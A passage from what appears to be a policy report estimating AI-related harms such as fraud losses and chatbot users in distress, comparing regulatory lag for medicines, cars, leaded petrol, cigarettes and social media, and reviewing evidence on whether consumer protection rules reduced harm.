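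Many victims report to neither agency. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates total losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are roughly seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation scaled up the FBI's figures by the same factor. If so, any errors in the FBI's AI label carry over to the $6.3 billion, and the estimate assumes that victims of AI scams are as likely to file complaints as other victims. The federation says AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's total already includes the complaints that mention AI.

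In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could help raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, or by about 34% a year. On that path, losses in 2025 would have been about $22.2 billion, slightly more than the FBI's total of $20.9 billion. The projection has been roughly right about the amount so far, but that doesn't show it was right about the cause. Losses had been growing even faster before ChatGPT, and only 4.3% of the losses in 2025 came with any mention of AI.

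### How far AI fraud is from $100 billion

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. How long recorded AI fraud would take to reach that amount in a single year depends on the starting figure *L*, in billions of dollars, and the annual growth rate *g*:

*years = ln(100 / L) / ln(1 + g)*.

The table uses two growth rates. Total losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025. Reports of malicious AI use rose about eightfold in three years, equivalent to doubling every year, though press attention probably inflated that rise. The results, rounded up to whole years, are calculations from these rates, not forecasts.

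| AI-related losses in 2025 | Growth of 26% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints that mention AI: $0.893 billion | 21 years (2046) | 7 years (2032) |
| Consumer Federation of America's estimate: $6.3 billion | 12 years (2037) | 4 years (2029) |

The projected date when AI fraud losses reach $100 billion in one year ranges from 2029 to 2046. Much of that range exists because the current amount of AI fraud is uncertain. At 26% growth, changing the starting figure moves the date by nine years. If the threshold is instead $100 billion in total losses from 2025 onwards, the latest date moves from 2046 to 2039.

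Both growth rates could fall if banks get better at stopping suspicious payments or criminals run out of easy victims. Even $100 billion is only about $680 per American household, and the federation estimates that online crime of all kinds already costs more than that each year. But the losses are uneven, and some victims lose their retirement savings.

### Distress among chatbot users

Psychological harm is harder to count than financial loss. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

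That is a very large number of people in possible danger, but it doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Many people are suicidal without ever using a chatbot, and some of them will tell a chatbot before anyone else. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people use a chatbot, which persuades 20 to get help and makes 10 worse. If it instead helped 10 and made 20 worse, the company would still report 1,000 users in distress.

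The signs are also hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, and a detector finds 900 of them while wrongly flagging just 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 999 people who were not in crisis, more than half of its total. A detector could also err in the other direction, by missing most people in crisis.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the figures depend partly on how much a company invests in detection, and that the criteria may change. A company that looked harder for suicidal users would report more of them, but might be safer than a rival that reported none. A rule that penalized companies for high numbers could therefore discourage them from looking.

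To measure harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or none, and follow what happened to them. The number of users in distress is still useful for deciding where to look for harm. If a change to the chatbot's responses prevented one suicide attempt per 10,000 such users, there would be 120 fewer attempts among 1.2 million users.

Incident databases do not give a rate of harm either. Booth reports that incidents involving people's interactions with AI, including delusions linked to chatbots, rose in 2025. Some deaths have led to lawsuits, which leave detailed records. Slower harms are much less visible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. All the accounts in its data came from people other than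 the children, such as journalists or litigants.

### Harms that counts cannot warn about

AI-enabled fraud and abusive deepfakes are clearly happening and probably growing, though nobody has measured how fast. Chatbots are also causing psychological harm, on an unknown scale. Some occupations may be losing jobs to AI, but incident databases are a poor way to detect this because employers rarely announce that AI was why they didn't hire someone.

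The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were more worried about cyberattacks and failures of critical infrastructure, but loss figures for these are especially weak. In 2025, the FBI received 16 ransomware complaints that mentioned AI and recorded no losses from them. Its ransomware figures don't normally include lost business, wages or equipment, and some victims don't report an amount. If criminals used AI to shut down a hospital's computers for a week, the total might include the ransom but not the cost of the cancelled operations.

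No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so there are no cases to count. If the chance of one had been 10% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared, there would still have been about a 66% chance of seeing none. At 50% a year, the chance of seeing none would have been about 6%. The absence of a catastrophe since 2022 is therefore good evidence against an extremely high annual risk, but hardly any evidence against a 10% risk, which most governments would find intolerable. It is even weaker evidence about next year's risk, because the models will be more capable.

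Near misses could give some warning. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, revealed a kind of failure that could do far more damage another time. The OECD's category of hazards could in principle include such events, even when nobody was hurt. In November 2026, however, it also included Norway's limits on new data centres, so a rise in the number of hazards could mean either that AI systems were escaping control more often or that governments were worrying more about electricity.

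## How long protection took for earlier technologies

Lawmakers sometimes responded to warnings about earlier products within a year and sometimes took half a century. In the table, regulatory lag is the time from the first credible warning until the first binding rule took effect.

| Product | First sale | First credible warning | First binding rule | Rule in full effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
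| Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested medicine (US) | September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 | June 1938 for new medicines, about 1940 for the rest of the Act | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, a sedative (US law) | October 1957, in West Germany | November 1961 | October 1962 | Mid-1980s, after a review of older medicines | 11 months |
| Motor cars (US) | 1896 | 1942 | 1966 Act, with most of the first standards in force from January 1968 | 1980s, as older cars left the road | 25 years |
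| Leaded petrol (US) | February 1923 | 1922 | 1973 limits, with the first step due in July 1975 | January 1996 | Over 50 years |
| Cigarettes (US) | 1880s, for machine-made ones | 1950 | 1965 Act, with warnings on packets from January 1966 | 2009 at the earliest, when a regulator gained power over the contents | 15 years |
| Social media for under-16s (Australia) | 2006 | 2011 | Passed November 2024, in force December 2025 | Not by June 2026 | 15 years |

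The median lag is about 15 years, but six well-known cases are far too few to predict the lag for a seventh. Several of the dates are also debatable. For cars, the warning is a 1942 paper by Hugh De Haven, who studied people who had survived long falls and concluded that better design could save lives in crashes. For cigarettes, the warning is the first large British and American studies to link smoking with lung cancer. For social media, it is an American Academy of Pediatrics report on risks such as cyberbullying, published five years after Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over.

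The lag also depends on which harm is considered. A 1998 US law already restricted the data that websites could collect from children under 13, so the first rule arguably came before the product if the concern is children's privacy rather than their mental health.

### Disasters, and bills already written

Congress acted fastest on medicines, both times after a disaster with an obvious cause. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The victims fell ill soon after taking it, so nobody needed years of statistics to identify the cause.

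The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, already existed and could respond at once. It assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons on the market. But selling an untested medicine was legal, so the FDA could seize the medicine only because its name was wrong. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none.

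The eight-month lag is misleading because a bill to replace the old law had already spent five years in Congress, according to a history by the FDA. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that politicians had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but that the bill was still stalled. The deaths sped up only the last part of a process that took five years from the bill's introduction.

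Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mainly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but a committee had greatly weakened his bill. In July 1962, newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Within three months, Congress passed a stronger bill that required manufacturers to prove that a medicine was effective as well as safe.

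Kelsey could hold up the application because of the 1938 Act. That Act was the most important rule on thalidomide for American patients, and Congress passed it 19 years before anyone sold the drug. The manufacturer still gave samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, and some babies were born with defects, but the United States escaped most of the harm.

Car crashes were at least as visible as poisonings, but protection took much longer. For decades, people mostly blamed drivers. De Haven argued that a hard dashboard or a rigid steering column could turn a survivable crash into a fatal one, an explanation that made the manufacturer responsible too. There was also no federal agency with the power to set safety standards for cars.

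In November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about dangerous car design. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. The scandal seems to have led Congress to act when 50,000 road deaths a year had not, perhaps because it gave people someone other than the driver to blame.

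### Slow poisons and useful products

The first warning about leaded petrol came in 1922, before it went on sale, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near busy roads. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers whether they had considered public health. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that they had no experimental data, but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

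In 1924, about a dozen workers who made the lead additive for petrol died, and others hallucinated or became paranoid. New York banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Emery Hayhurst was an Ohio health official and, though few people knew it, a paid consultant to the manufacturer. He argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisoning.

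Hayhurst's test would have worked for the elixir but not for a poison that accumulates in the body. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the same conference that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or government noticed.

The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 people, including drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might still cause disease and asked for further research. The government never funded that research, and according to Needleman and Gee, the industry paid for all the research on the additive over the next 40 years.

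By the mid-1930s, at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, which was added to prevent engine knock. Alcohol could also prevent knock, but in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it called entirely safe. An existing agency can therefore delay protection as well as speed it up, if its officials accept the industry's evidence.

Independent scientists eventually showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. Car manufacturers also needed unleaded petrol because they were adopting catalytic converters to clean exhaust fumes, and lead ruins the platinum inside them, as an account from the Oxford Lead Symposium explains.

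The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1973) set the first national limits on the average lead content of petrol within three years of opening. The limits were due to fall from 1.7 grams a gallon in 1975 to 0.6 in 1978. The industry fought them as far as the Supreme Court and lost. EPA (1985) then cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1. Under EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996), sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in January 1996, so full protection came 22 years after the first national limits.

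Cigarettes had almost all the features that make regulation slow. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, and many smokers never get it. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and many of them were addicted. Tobacco companies funded their own research and disputed other researchers' findings. One executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". When Congress acted, it required a mild warning on packets and stopped the states from requiring a stronger one.

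The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames such delays partly on businesses that see only the short-term cost of precaution, and partly on scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. The scientists' caution is easier to defend because it leads to fewer false alarms, but a government that waits for the same level of proof leaves people exposed in the meantime.

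Australia's age limit for social media shows that politicians can act before scientists agree. In June 2024, the opposition leader promised to raise the minimum age to 16. The government adopted the policy and rushed it through parliament that November, according to 24 Chasa's *Митовете за забраната на социалните мрежи за деца*, a Bulgarian newspaper article that cites Politico. Some of the campaigners were parents whose children had died by suicide after online bullying. Research supported concern about teenagers, but had not shown that an age limit alone would improve their mental health.

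Platforms in Australia had to block under-16s from 10 December 2025 or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million (The Straits Times, *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access*). Six months later, 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media, according to a study reported in *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some may have been watching public videos without an account, which the law allows. Still, a figure that high suggests that the date a rule takes effect can be a poor guide to when it changes behaviour.

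### How long it takes to write a rule

Even an agency that already has legal powers can take years to use them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety standards on matters from scaffolding to toxic dust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, measured how long OSHA took to issue each of its 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010.

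OSHA took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, to issue a workplace standard, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). It spent 54 of those months on work before publishing a proposal and the other 39 on consultation and revision. The slowest standard, for scaffolds on building sites, took 19 years.

These figures are more systematic than a list of famous disasters because the auditors included every significant standard OSHA finished. But they measured from when OSHA first announced it was working on a standard, which could be long after doctors or workers had noticed the hazard. They also left unfinished standards out of the average. OSHA started on a standard for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, in 1997 and finished it in 2016, four years after the audit. Including cases like that would raise the average.

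The fastest standard took OSHA 15 months. It updated exposure limits for hundreds of substances at once, and a court struck it down. OSHA then spent more than eight years on a standard for injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting, which Congress cancelled within months. A regulator may therefore lose in court by skipping steps or run out of political support while completing them all.

GAO attributes the delays mainly to extra procedures introduced since 1980, changing priorities and unusually strict review by judges. For example, OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each affected industry. Its staff often need to visit workplaces to assess this, but they generally can't enter for this purpose unless the employer agrees. Getting approval for an industry survey also takes at least a year.

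Deadlines seem to speed up regulation. Congress or the courts set timetables for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 months for the other 49. Some of the difference may be because Congress chose urgent or simple cases, and it also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine. The 1966 car safety act gave officials less than five months to issue the first standards, and they met that deadline largely by adapting existing ones.

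OSHA takes about 50% longer to adopt rules than the EPA and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). Given OSHA's 93 months, those ratios imply about five years at the EPA and less than four at the Transportation Department.

The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* claims that since 2001 people have adopted technology faster while governments have responded to complex problems more slowly. OSHA's record shows no steady slowdown. It took an average of 70 months to issue a standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. OSHA may not be typical, but even if regulation stays at the same speed, it will fall further behind as technology gets faster.

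### When the alarm was wrong

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has published the best-known collection of missed warnings. The first volume, in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In every case, someone gave a warning and nobody acted in time. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable examples. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Japan.

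In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms from earlier literature. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They judged that only four cases met this definition.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, had damaged some sensitive mountain forests. For another third or so, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that regulators had never acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers.

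One of the four genuine false alarms was swine flu in 1976. That January, a new strain infected 12 soldiers at a New Jersey base and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. By March, government advisers had recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford committed $135 million to vaccine production. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

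The advisers reasonably wanted to avoid another late vaccine. In the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, vaccines had come too late for most people. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was clearer evidence of an epidemic, but officials feared that distribution would then take too long. Storing the vaccine would have cost almost as much as giving it immediately, but would have avoided the deaths from an unnecessary vaccine.

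The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms and that fear of false alarms should not prevent justified precaution.

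Four out of 88 is not the error rate of precautionary rules, because the 88 cases came from critics of regulation, not from a complete list of such rules. The definition also excludes rules that cost billions to prevent a tiny but real risk, which is what many critics mean by overregulation. Hansen and Tickner also left out alarms that regulators rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. A government that acted on every early warning would have withdrawn that vaccine. Anyone who wants faster regulation needs to count such cases, because they show the harm that acting too quickly can do.

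Genetic engineering shows that scientists and officials can sometimes act before any harm occurs. In 1974, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules in 1976, six years before regulators approved the first medicine made this way, human insulin. The institutes relaxed the rules as researchers found that the dangers were smaller than they had feared. Acting early caused some delay but did not stop the technology.

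The rules applied only to laboratories that received federal money. That was enough at first, because most of the relevant research depended on federal funding. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government would usually need a law to bind them.

### What these delays suggest about AI

Historians write about leaded petrol because it poisoned people, and a collection of such disasters leaves out the harms that regulators prevented. Suppose experts gave credible warnings about 100 new products, 20 of which were dangerous, and regulators dealt with ten of those before anyone was hurt. The collection would contain only the other ten, so a reader would conclude that regulators always act too late, although they had acted in time in half the dangerous cases. It would also omit the 80 harmless products, which regulators were right to leave alone.

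Hindsight also affects which warning counts as the first. For cars, it could be in 1899, when a car killed a pedestrian in New York, or in 1965, when Nader published his book. The lag until the 1968 standards would then be 68 years or two years, instead of 25. Mansfield Clark's 1922 letter looks decisive now because he was right, but to an official at the time it was one chemist's opinion, with much less expert support than the fear of swine flu had in 1976.

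For AI, too, the length of the lag depends on which warning one counts from. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine that pursued the wrong purpose. Counting from then, the lag is already more than 60 years. One could instead count from May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The European Union adopted its AI Act only a year later, though it had proposed the law before the statement.

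The reasons for past delays are a more useful guide to AI than the average delay, because AI can cause both sudden and gradual harm. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week would resemble the elixir, because the victims would be visible and investigators could probably trace the cause. Legislators might then act within a year, especially if someone had already drafted a bill. A loss of entry-level jobs would be more like leaded petrol, because the effects would build slowly, experts would argue about the cause, and employers would come to rely on AI.

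Even when a disaster speeds up the law, the change comes too late for the first victims. That may be tolerable when a product kills 100 people before inspectors recover it, but it would not be in an AI-assisted pandemic. American law worked best with thalidomide and genetic engineering, where officials already had some power to say no.

AI could also change a great deal while an agency wrote a rule. METR's latest figures put the longest time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, OSHA's average of 93 months would allow for

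*93 / 3.6 ≈ 26 doublings*,

or growth of about 60 million times. Nobody should treat that as a forecast. But even if each doubling took a year, the time horizon would grow more than 200-fold, from one week to about four years of skilled work. In the eight months between the first elixir deaths and the 1938 Act, it would grow almost fivefold at the current rate. A rule that named specific abilities or models could be out of date before it took effect.

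Leaded petrol did more damage over the decades because motorists burned more of it, not because lead became more poisonous. Harm from AI likewise depends on how many people use it, how often something goes wrong and how much damage each failure does, so it will not necessarily double when capability doubles.

Harm can also stay flat for several doublings of AI's time horizon and then jump. A swindler who needs one convincing email gains little when AI can work for two weeks instead of one. But suppose breaking into a power company takes ten days of skilled work. A model with a one-week time horizon would usually fail, while one with a one-month horizon would usually succeed if the company had not improved its defences. A regulator who waited for injuries before acting would see almost none until the attack worked.

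## Did consumer protection reduce harm once it was in force?

To find out whether a rule reduced harm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. The simplest method is to compare harm before and after the rule took effect, but other things change too. Road deaths might fall after a safety law because of the law, better hospitals or a recession that led people to drive less.

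A stronger method, which economists call difference-in-differences, is to also track a similar group that the rule does not cover. If losses fall by 10% in the covered group and 4% in the other, the rule probably accounts for about six percentage points of the drop, provided that losses would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars in the United States. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. About 36,000 people died on American roads that year, so by this estimate the toll would have been more than twice as high without the standards.

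NHTSA acknowledges on its website, quoted by the journalist Jensen, that no database could produce an exact figure for lives saved. Its researchers evaluate one safety feature at a time and add up the results in a statistical model, which Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes. They can compare crashes of cars built just before a manufacturer added a feature with crashes of cars built just after. Better hospitals would help the occupants of both, so they can't explain the difference. But small errors can add up over many features and five decades, and NHTSA's announcement gives no margin of error.

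Manufacturers would also have fitted some of these features without being told to. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, try to separate the effect of the rules from what manufacturers did voluntarily. Their totals for 1968 to 2019, in 2019 dollars, are:

| | Attributed to the rules | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including fuel to carry the extra weight | $586 billion | $464 billion |
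| Economic savings, such as medical bills and lost wages | $2,268 billion | $1,444 billion |
| All benefits, including longer and healthier lives | $10,888 billion | $6,423 billion |

Even without assigning a monetary value to life itself, the rules saved nearly four times what they cost. NHTSA was evaluating its own work, and the share of savings it credited to the rules depends on assumptions about what manufacturers would have done without them. But the rules would have lost money only if NHTSA had overstated the economic savings almost fourfold.

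Some of the credit belongs to other policies. Seat belts account for more than half of the 613,501 lives saved in NHTSA's earlier estimate for 1960 to 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Belts only work when people wear them, and from the mid-1980s most states passed laws requiring their use. Simons and colleagues do not count the cost of the campaigns that encouraged belt use.

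The best-known objection came from the economist Sam Peltzman in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He noted that engineering studies implied deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. He then projected from earlier trends how many people would have died without regulation, and found that the actual number was no lower. He attributed this to drivers taking less care when they feel safer, which researchers call risk compensation. His national figures suggested that fewer car occupants had died but more pedestrians had.

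Peltzman's result depended on his projection being right. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984), Robert Crandall and John Graham found signs that drivers took more risks, but they also found that the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger than the harm from that added risk-taking.

States introduced seat-belt laws at different times, which gave later researchers a better comparison. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used it in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) and found that belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it led to more careless driving. However, belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. Vehicle standards almost certainly saved a great many lives, but the figure of 860,000 may well be too high.

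### Caps that parents left off

Since the early 1970s, American manufacturers have had to sell aspirin in packaging that young children find hard to open. W. Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that this requirement had not reduced aspirin poisonings below their existing downward trend. He also estimated that about 3,500 more young children a year were being poisoned by other painkillers. He thought parents trusted the safety caps and became careless about where they kept medicines, or got tired of struggling with the caps and left them off.

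Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the packaging rules, looked at deaths instead. In a 1996 study of oral prescription medicines, he allowed for changes in medicine use and for the general decline in fatal accidents among children. He estimated that the packaging had cut the death rate by up to 45%, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992. His 2002 study of aspirin found a 34% reduction.

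Both men could be partly right. A cap that delays a toddler may mean she swallows three tablets instead of thirty, which would prevent a death but not a poisoning. Their disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about safety features that invite trust, because a parent who switches on a chatbot's "teen mode" may stop asking what the teenager talks to it about.

### What caution costs patients

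The 1962 law that followed thalidomide required manufacturers to prove that a new medicine worked. Peltzman examined its effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). New drug introductions in the United States fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. He concluded that patients had lost much more by missing good drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

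Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and that a simple count gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Drug companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries, in which case the decline would have happened in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the American rules roughly halved it, and other causes explain the rest of the fall.

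Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. When officials reviewed medicines approved before 1962, they judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 30%) ineffective, including some that patients had been buying for decades.

Congress later sped up the process without dropping the requirement for proof. From 1992, drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to medicines saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe took at most 56,000. So some of the harm from slow approval had come from a shortage of staff, which money could fix. But rushing reviews can also cause harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just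 before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons.

These studies are the main evidence that delay can hurt the people it is meant to protect. A list of the regulator's mistakes never includes patients who died because the drug they needed was not yet approved. Pre-market approval for AI would cause the same hidden harm if, for example, it delayed a tool that detects cancer earlier than doctors can.

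### Fees that banks could no longer charge

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 limited the fees banks could charge on consumer credit cards, but didn't cover cards for small businesses. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014) used the business cards as a comparison group in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, with data on 160 million accounts.

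The fee limits cut borrowing costs by an estimated 1.6% of the average daily balance each year, or $48 for someone who owes $3,000. For people with low credit scores, the estimated saving was more than 5.3%, or $159 on the same debt. The study estimated the total saving at $11.9 billion a year, but earlier versions put it at $12.6 billion and $20.8 billion, so the total is much less certain than a single figure suggests.

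Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that banks recovered lost fees by raising interest rates or lending less, although many economists would expect them to. They could not examine longer-run effects on investment or industry structure. If banks made up for the lost income by charging small businesses more, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate how much consumers saved.

Scott Nelson studied the Act's limits on raising interest rates in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*. He found that consumers gained on balance, with riskier borrowers paying less but some safer ones facing higher prices. Such a rule can therefore make credit too expensive for some consumers.

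The Act also included a much weaker protection. It required statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. In a 2013 draft, Agarwal and colleagues found that this raised the share of account holders making the 36-month payment by 0.5 percentage points, from a base of 5.7%. The later version found no evidence of a change in total payments. The limit on fees had a far larger effect on the same banks and customers than this disclosure did.

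### Refunds for tricked bank customers

Criminals often persuade people to send them money by bank transfer, for example by posing as a seller or a police officer. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers tricked this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half of the refund. The victim doesn't have to find the criminal or show whether AI wrote the messages.

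Payment Systems Regulator (2026) figures show that victims got back 88% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first 18 months, a total of £316 million. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. The rule is clearly working as compensation for the people it covers.

It is harder to establish whether the rule reduces fraud. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (Frontier Economics, 2026), commissioned by the regulator, compares the rule's first year with April to December 2023. After seasonal adjustment, monthly losses were about 21% lower, equivalent to £73 million a year. Chance is very unlikely to explain a fall of that size. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the fall it caused.

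Frontier Economics therefore looked at which firms improved. Among the five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments, the rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by no more than 23%, and at some it didn't fall at all. The Payment Systems Regulator considers this "a clear sign the incentives are working as intended". But a firm with an unusually bad record would probably have improved somewhat anyway, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Interviews add some support, since firms said the rule had led them to hold suspicious payments and monitor incoming money more closely, though they also had other reasons to do so.

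Banks dispute that fraud fell. UK Finance (2026), their trade association, counted losses of £576.4 million from such scams in 2025, up 19%. The findings differ partly because UK Finance records a scam when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics records it when the victim sends the money. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of those in UK Finance's 2025 figures began before the rule. But UK Finance objects that counting by payment date misses recent scams that victims have not yet noticed. To make the comparison fairer, Frontier Economics counted only scams reported within six months in both periods, so its results leave out those that took longer to come to light.

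Losses kept rising in 2026, up 22% to £316 million in the first half of the year, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). Delayed reports of investment fraud can't explain the whole increase. The breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026) implies that investment fraud accounted for about £28 million of the £57 million increase. Another £27 million came from fake sales and upfront fees, which victims usually notice sooner.

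The rule was in force throughout both periods, so the increase does not show that it failed. Fraud might have grown faster without it. But refunds have not stopped fraud from growing, and the fall that Frontier Economics measured may not last.

The balance of costs and benefits is also close:

| Effect | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured fraud | £73 million |
| Extra costs for payment firms | −£44 million to −£56 million |
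| **Net benefit** | **£17 million to £29 million** |
| Likely fall in scams not yet reported | £18 million |
| Rise in scams that send money abroad | −£39 million |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−£4 million to £8 million** |

This calculation leaves out refunds because they move the loss from victims to payment firms. The adjustment for foreign scams is a pessimistic assumption. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, and losses from them almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, but nobody knows how many of the criminals responsible would otherwise have used British accounts. Frontier Economics thinks the true net benefit is probably positive because it judges that fraud would have grown without the rule, which is plausible but can't be observed.

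There is little evidence so far that expecting a refund has made customers careless, the form of risk compensation that firms feared. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, though they told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove. The regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. The effect could still appear as more people hear about refunds.

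### Privacy with no agreed measure of harm

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted how companies use personal data since May 2018. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz compared travel websites affected by the law with similar ones elsewhere in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*. The number of consumers that a data company could observe fell by about 12.5%. Those who remained were easier to track over time, probably because some of the people who left had already been deleting their cookies, the small files that identify a returning visitor. The law let them opt out of tracking instead.

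The GDPR hurt some smaller companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites. One week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google or Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both the privacy gain and the loss of competition had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

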